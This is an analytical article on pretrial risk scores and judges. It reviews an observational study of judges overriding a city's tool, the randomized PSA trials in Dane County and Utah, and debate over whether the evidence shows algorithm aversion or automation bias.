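Misconduct means missing court or being rearrested, and both rates cover only released defendants. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks people the same way has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made the choice of whom to release less accurate.

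The city, which Angelova and colleagues don't name, was one of the first places in the country to use a pretrial tool. It developed its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The version in the study gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new crime, about 16% of cases. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

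The judges paid attention to the recommendation, as release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points where it switched from release to detention. But they overrode it in 18% of cases overall, rejecting 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

Because of selective feedback, the researchers had no outcomes for people the tool would have released but the judge jailed. They estimated the missing outcomes in three steps:

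1. Judges worked rotating shifts, so within a given shift and period it was close to chance which judge a defendant got. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, and the lenient judges' cases could stand in for those of the strict ones.
2. Among defendants with scores below a certain cutoff, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how often these defendants would fail if judges released all of them, which is what the tool would do at that cutoff.
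3. They repeated this for other cutoffs until they had covered the range of the judges' release rates.

For the whole sample, the line reached 14.7% at full release. For defendants the tool recommended releasing, it reached 13.8%.

### Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool

An estimated 90% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool would have had at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the score at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offenses and missed court dates a year.

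They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. That range is much wider than the one for the 90% figure, which starts at about 78%.

The tool was only slightly better than random selection. Releasing the 84.5% of defendants it recommended for release would have produced a misconduct rate of 13.8%, compared with 14.7% for releasing the same number at random. The judges did badly even against this tool because their own choices were poor.

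In fact, the estimates imply something quite surprising about the people in jail. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those failed. If the rate for everyone would have been 14.7%, then the rate x for the jailed defendants satisfies:

0.83 × 15.9% + 0.17 × x = 14.7%

This gives x = 9%, so the people judges jailed would have been safer on average than those they released. That is hard to believe of experienced judges, and the estimate is very imprecise. The margin of error in the 14.7% alone means x could be anything from zero to about 21%.

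The conclusion depends on the extended lines. Without them, and assuming either that all jailed defendants would have failed or that none would have, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The lines are fairly flat because judges who released more people didn't have higher misconduct rates. If the lenient judges were better at spotting risk, the lines would be too flat, and the tool would look better than it was.

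However, some judges released over 95% of defendants, so the lines didn't have to extend very far. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious version that extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made worst-case assumptions about the rest. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

The judges also do not seem to have simply been pursuing other goals. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crime or only violent crime. When they weighted each failure by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When they divided the defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group.

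### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the tool. Judges' records in the first half of the period predicted their records in the second half, so this wasn't just luck. A judge expected from the early cases to be one point worse than the tool was about 0.7 points worse in the later ones.

Angelova and colleagues couldn't identify the best individual judges with much confidence, so they compared two groups. The "high-skill" group was the judges for whom there was weaker evidence that they did worse than the tool, and the other group was everyone else. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a background as a prosecutor didn't predict skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

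The difference seems to come from how the groups used information that the tool left out. Less skilled judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight to pretrial staff's warnings that a defendant might threaten others, which were better predictors. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

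Both groups therefore used facts that the tool lacked, but the less skilled judges made worse decisions than if they had ignored those facts.

At the same risk score, less skilled judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail. Money bail can sort defendants only if the judge can guess what each can pay. High-skill judges were about 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions. If those conditions prevent misconduct, high-skill judges may appear better at predicting risk partly because they reduce it.

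The study also found that judges became stricter after hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release was accused of homicide or another very serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case provided little information about the next defendants or the judge's own decisions. Over the next four shifts, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, then recovered. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. It occurred mainly among people the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct among released defendants barely changed.

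The less skilled judges cut releases by 5.6 points, while the more skilled judges showed no drop. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant, but judges overall clearly reacted. Their reaction is some of the best evidence from real courts that a single alarming case can make judges depart from a useful score.

### When to defer and when to override

By the definitions used here, the typical judge in this city showed algorithm aversion, because the tool was more accurate than the judge and deserved more weight than it got. But telling every judge to follow the score would be a mistake, because some judges improved on it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about overrides is right for every judge.

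The study's figures allow a rough comparison, including with a hypothetical worthless score. Suppose that a court sees 1,000 defendants and releases 845 of them, the share that the tool recommended:

| Who chooses the 845 | Misconduct rate | Released defendants who fail |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill judges | 12.3% | 104 |
| The validated tool | 13.8% | 117 |
| A worthless score | 14.7% | 124 |
| The average judge | 16.2% | 137 |
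| Less skilled judges | 17.3% | 146 |

The gap between the two groups of judges is probably exaggerated, because Angelova and colleagues used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure them. But the order is still informative. A high-skill judge adds 13 failures by deferring to the validated tool and 20 by deferring to the worthless score.

The average judge would apparently have fewer failures even by following the worthless score. This does not support using the score, because drawing lots would do just as well, and no court should jail people by lottery. If the judges' choices really were worse than chance, the better remedy would be to release more people. By the study's estimates, releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, although the total number of failures would rise because more people would be free.

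An untested score could be as good as this city's tool, no better than chance, or misleading for some groups. A court can't tell which from the override rate. Overriding 18% of recommendations was too much for most judges here, but if the score were worthless, judges would have no reason to follow any recommendation that their own evidence didn't support. Before a court tells its judges when to defer, it needs to find out what happened to the people they released. It can use those records to test both the score and the judges.

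## Randomized trials of a risk score with real judges

Bail records show how often judges depart from a score but not what they would have decided without it, which a randomized trial can show. In trials in Wisconsin and Utah, courts gave judges the PSA in about half of cases, chosen at random. Judges who had the score moved modestly toward its recommendations but still rejected many of them. This is the strongest evidence that judges don't simply follow scores. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, because even a small move toward a score is too much if the score predicts poorly.

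### Even and odd case numbers in Dane County

The first trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. For even-numbered cases, staff added a printout to the case file with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's release conditions matrix. Files for odd-numbered cases had no printout. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, though experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

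The judge at these hearings was a court commissioner, who chose between a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return) and cash bail. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so a defendant given cash bail has to deposit the full amount. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. Commissioners could reject the PSA's recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

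*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), notes that the prosecutor and the defense lawyer got the printout as well as the commissioner. The trial therefore measured the overall effect of introducing the score in court, including any arguments the lawyers based on it, and not only how far the commissioner trusted it.

The trial's reports give no sign that anyone had validated the PSA on Dane County defendants beforehand, though the score had been tested extensively elsewhere.

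Imai and colleagues analyzed the first year of cases, counting only each defendant's first arrest in the period. That left 1,891 cases, each with a year of follow-up. About 29% of the defendants missed court, 28% were accused of a new crime and 6% of a new violent crime. Commissioners set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it, a difference with a margin of error of about four percentage points. None of the three outcomes differed clearly between the groups.

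### Shifts that cancel out

The average hides two changes in opposite directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, sorted the same 1,891 cases by what the PSA recommended, whether or not the commissioner saw it. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| PSA's recommendation | Cases | Cash bail, PSA withheld | Cash bail, PSA shown | Change in points |
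|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 1,212 | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 |
| Cash bail | 679 | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 |
| All cases | 1,891 | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 |

Commissioners became more lenient where the PSA advised leniency and harsher where it advised cash bail. The first change could be due to chance on its own (p = 0.08), but the second probably isn't (p = 0.03). Overall, their decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it, an increase that would be unlikely by chance.

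That 69.9% matters for reading the result. Commissioners who had never seen the recommendation already agreed with it in seven cases out of ten, so the PSA could increase agreement only in the other three. A fairer measure of its effect is the share of those disagreements that it removed:

(75.5 − 69.9) / (100 − 69.9) = 19%

The plausible range runs from about 6% to 32%. The estimate happens to be very close to the result of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, where online participants' agreement with a computer program rose from 71.7% to 77.3% after they saw its advice. The two tasks were quite different, but there's no sign here that working in a real court made people much more or less deferential.

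Imai and colleagues also saw hints of opposite effects for men and women. The rate of cash bail fell from 20.9% to 16.2% among women and rose from 26.4% to 28.2% among men. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The interim sample included only about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reported the full results, which showed modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. The clearest example is defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity. Commissioners gave them signature bonds in 58% of cases without the PSA and 45% with it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for nearly all of the difference.

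New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The PSA also made no significant difference to missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA didn't sort Dane County's defendants well. Defendants missed court at surprisingly similar rates across its six failure-to-appear scores, and the PSA's other scores did little better. The comparison may understate the PSA's accuracy because it included anyone who spent at least one day out of jail. If people with high scores spent more of the period locked up, they had less time to miss court or commit a crime.

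The second explanation is that bail itself hardly affected behavior, so even a large change in decisions would barely change outcomes. Griffin and colleagues estimate, for example, that only about 5% of defendants would fail with a signature bond but not with low cash bail. Among defendants who scored 5, about 13 more in every 100 got cash bail. If one in 20 of those additional defendants responded to it, the county would have prevented fewer than one failure per 100 defendants. The flat outcomes are therefore very weak evidence of how much commissioners relied on the score.

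### Counting mistakes nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether commissioners made fewer mistakes with the PSA. They count two kinds. A missed risk is a signature bond for someone who then fails, and a needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have been fine with a signature bond. Because of selective feedback, courts can observe missed risks but not needless bail. (Some people with cash bail pay and go home, but then they have money at stake.)

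Random assignment gets around this. The two groups contain about the same share of people who would be fine with a signature bond. If more of those people got signature bonds in one group, then fewer of them must have got cash bail. The unseen mistakes in each group remain unknown, but the difference between the groups doesn't. The new-crime counts in Imai and colleagues' slightly earlier version of the data give these figures per 100 cases:

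| Decision and what the defendant would do on a signature bond | PSA withheld | PSA shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 52.4 | 53.1 | +0.7 |
| Signature bond, new crime (missed risk) | 22.4 | 21.3 | −1.1 |
| Cash bail, no new crime (needless bail) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 |
| Cash bail, new crime (correct) | Unknown | Unknown | +1.1 |

The last two changes are the first two with their signs reversed. With the PSA, there were 1.7 fewer mistakes of both kinds combined per 100 cases, but the margin of error is about seven either way, so the true effect could be a moderate improvement or a moderate harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for defendants' records, which should narrow the margin somewhat, and they also find no significant difference for any outcome.

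*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on the method, shows that it needs only two familiar figures from each group: how many people the court releases, and how many of all defendants are both released and fail. The method adds a way to trade these figures off by requiring the court to state how bad needless bail is compared with a missed risk. The table counts these two errors equally. A county that considers a week in jail worse than a missed court date would weight the third row more heavily.

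The method also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption might fail if a lawyer told a client about a high score, but this seems unlikely to happen often enough to matter much.

### The recommendation alone was harsher

No court let the PSA decide cases by itself, but researchers know its recommendation in every case. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants. When commissioners decided without seeing the recommendation, they imposed cash bail on 25%. Where their decisions in those cases differed from the PSA's recommendation, the recommendation was harsher 69% of the time.

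Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's mistakes with the commissioner's. When the PSA advised a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail, they could not observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. They therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had, and used both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

Even allowing for that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than commissioners did, especially for non-white defendants. Rates of missed risks mostly didn't differ significantly. For violent crime, the PSA's total error rate was clearly higher. For missed court dates, commissioners did clearly better only if a needless bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The PSA didn't do clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

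This result is weaker evidence against the score than it seems. If only about 5% of defendants will be arrested for violence, a rule that gives cash bail to 36% of them must produce more needless bail than one that gives it to 25%, however well the score ranks people. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score together with the cutoff in Dane County's matrix, and local officials could have changed the cutoff without changing the score.

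### Utah, where judges were harsher than the score

The Utah trial shows how much the cutoff and local practice matter. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties, again using only each person's first arrest in the study. The courts randomized by defendant, so someone arrested again stayed in the same group. The trial excluded people whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read.

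Utah judges make their first decision about release without a hearing or arguments from either side. They log into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, in half of the trial's cases, the PSA. They can also look up the defendant's criminal history. One might expect judges with so little other information to rely heavily on a score.

They didn't. The trial's figures, as shares of all cases in each group, are:

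| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without bail | Released without bail | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release without bail | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Something stricter | Released without bail | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Something stricter | Not released without bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The last row is what remains after the other three. The paper's wording is not entirely clear on whether the second row refers to all cases or only to those with a release recommendation. If it referred only to those, the PSA would have recommended release much more often in one group than in the other, which is very unlikely under random assignment.

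Judges released 23.6% of defendants without bail when they saw the PSA, compared with 18.3% when they didn't. In a sample this large, a gap of five percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it came from cases where the PSA recommended release without bail. In those cases, the release rate rose from 20% to 28%, so judges who saw the PSA still rejected 72% of its recommendations for release. In the other cases, the rate rose from about 15% to 16%.

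The PSA removed about 10% of the disagreements between judges and the score in Utah, compared with 19% in Dane County by the same measure. Yet the average effect on decisions was much larger in Utah, because judges there were nearly always harsher than the score and the changes added up. In Dane County, judges were sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient than the score, so the changes canceled out. A trial's average effect therefore depends on the direction of the disagreements as well as on how much judges rely on the score.

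The Utah recommendations did help predict risk. Among people whom judges released without seeing the PSA, 9.8% had new criminal activity within two years when the PSA also favored release, compared with 17.4% when it didn't. Among those given cash bail, the figures were 14.0% and 23.1%. So the people whom only the judges favored releasing did worse (17.4%) than the people whom only the PSA favored releasing (14.0%), though some of the latter were probably in jail for part of the time, which would lower their rate. With that caveat, the pattern looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias. The extra releases didn't clearly increase crime either. New criminal activity works out to about 16% of all defendants without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could be chance.

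### Scoring what a decision would change

In the Utah paper, Imai and colleagues argue that courts are asking risk scores the wrong question. The PSA predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail. A judge also needs to know what the defendant will do with bail, because bail is worth imposing only if it changes something. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

Here p₀ is the risk without bail, p₁ is the risk with bail, H is the harm from a new crime and C is the harm from imposing bail, including any time in jail. Suppose that H is 1 and C is 0.1, and that two defendants each have a 30% risk without bail. Bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% and leave the second's at 30%. It is worth imposing only on the first, because it would prevent an expected harm of 0.2 for the first defendant and 0 for the second, and C is 0.1. Both defendants would get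 the same score from an ordinary risk assessment.

The proposed "triage score" goes further by sorting defendants into four groups: those who would not reoffend with or without bail, those who would reoffend only without bail, those who would reoffend either way, and those who would reoffend only with bail, perhaps because it made them lose a job. A court could then assign a value to each decision for each group. For example, it could treat jailing someone who would not reoffend either way as worse than jailing someone who would reoffend either way.

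Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, since each defendant gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues estimate the values by restricting how these combine and assuming that the files contain everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's behavior. The assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the files that judges read and used a language model to turn the officers' written accounts into data. But a judge might still recognize a name or know an officer's habits. The paper provides a framework but doesn't build a triage score that a court could use.

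If the Dane County estimate is right and bail changes the behavior of only one defendant in 20, this proposal addresses a bigger problem than the PSA's accuracy. It also makes validation harder, because a court would have to test predictions about the effects of its decisions, which it can't do using only ordinary records of who missed court.

### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

In their review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should ease fears that these tools cause automation bias. They rely on the lack of a significant effect in Dane County, high override rates in several studies, and Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, in which the effect of the recommendations shrank over time.

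The evidence suggests that judges do not treat a risk score as a command. In Dane County, commissioners who saw a recommendation for cash bail rejected it 48% of the time. Even at the top of the plausible range, the PSA removed only about a third of disagreements. The Utah results, which appeared after the review, are consistent with this, as are those from Kentucky, where much of the initial effect faded within a few years. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after the introduction of risk tools, though more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

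So the reviewers are right that judges don't defer wholesale to these tools. Their reassurance about automation bias is harder to support, partly because of how they read the trial. They say that judges who had the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is how often commissioners agreed with it without seeing it. When commissioners did see it, they agreed 76% of the time. The two papers cited for the trial use the same interim cases, so they amount to one result. The review doesn't cite the final report, which found significant shifts toward the recommendations.

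They also call the trial reasonably powered. That's fair for measuring the PSA's average effect on decisions, but not for telling whether the PSA led commissioners into mistakes. On balance, the PSA changed about 5.6 decisions in every 100. Even if all those changes had been mistakes, the simple comparison of error rates would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

A separate problem is that the Dane County trial included 1,891 defendants but very few judges. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, say that a single judge took part, while the county's own documents refer to commissioners in the plural. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city differed widely in how well they used the same tool, so one or a few commissioners could be far from typical. More trials would help, and the Access to Justice Lab (2018),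 the Harvard group that ran the Dane County study, had a similar one under way in Polk County, Iowa, by May 2018 and planned another in Linn County.

Most importantly, neither trial varied the quality of the score; every judge who saw a score saw a real PSA. Commissioners dropped a fifth of their disagreements with the PSA when they saw it, but they might have dropped none, or just as many, if the score had been worthless. Laboratory experiments have used shifted scores and loaded dice, but no trial has done this with real defendants, for ethical reasons.

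Dane County comes closest to such a test, though nobody intended it as one. If Griffin and colleagues are right that the PSA barely separated high risks from low ones there, commissioners had little reason to give signature bonds 13 percentage points less often to people who scored 5. That would be a modest case of automation bias toward a score that had been validated elsewhere but not locally. The evidence is only suggestive, since the PSA may have been more accurate than the released defendants' records made it look. But this reading fits the final results at least as well as the conclusion that there was no cause for concern.

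### How a trial's design can change the answer

Raji and Liu raise a different doubt, which is that a trial may change the very habit it sets out to measure. The standard analysis treats each case as separate, so that seeing a score in one case has no effect on the next. But one person decides hundreds of cases in a row and may settle on a general policy toward the score. Raji and Liu describe three features of a trial that could influence that policy:

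| Feature of the trial | Expected effect on reliance |
|---|---|
| A larger share of cases come with a score | Rises, as the judge gets used to having it |
| A larger share of scores are "high risk" | Falls, as the judge runs out of capacity to act on them |
| The judge sees more of the score's mistakes | Falls, as the judge loses trust |

In their simplest model of the first effect, a judge ignores the score until the share of past cases that came with one passes some threshold, then follows it. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of cases would find no effect. If the county then showed it in every case, the judge would follow it every time. Dane County made this kind of change in January 2020, when it began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody.

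No real judge is that mechanical, but a milder version is plausible. If reliance rose in proportion to exposure, the 19% from the trial with half exposure would become 38% under full use.

Judges might also apply what they learn from the scores to cases without them. A commissioner who notices that the PSA penalizes missed court dates could start to weigh them more heavily in every case. This would make decisions with and without scores more alike, so the trial would understate the score's influence. Something like this happened in Green and Chen's experiment, where people who saw scores for earlier defendants made better unaided estimates for later ones. Imai and colleagues tested whether one Dane County case affected the next and reported evidence against it, but a slow change in a commissioner's habits would probably be harder to detect.

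The second and third effects could make a trial overstate or understate how much judges elsewhere rely on risk scores. Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail in 36% of cases. Judges in a county with a higher cutoff would see fewer warnings and might take each one more seriously. The third effect requires judges to learn about the score's mistakes, and selective feedback hides many of them.

Raji and Liu explored these models with simulations based on the Dane County data. The models don't show that any judge behaved this way. Economists who face the same problem in other fields randomize twice. In courts, researchers would give some judges the score in a quarter of their cases, others in half and others in all, then compare reliance between the groups of judges as well as between cases. Such a trial would need dozens of judges, far more than Dane County had.
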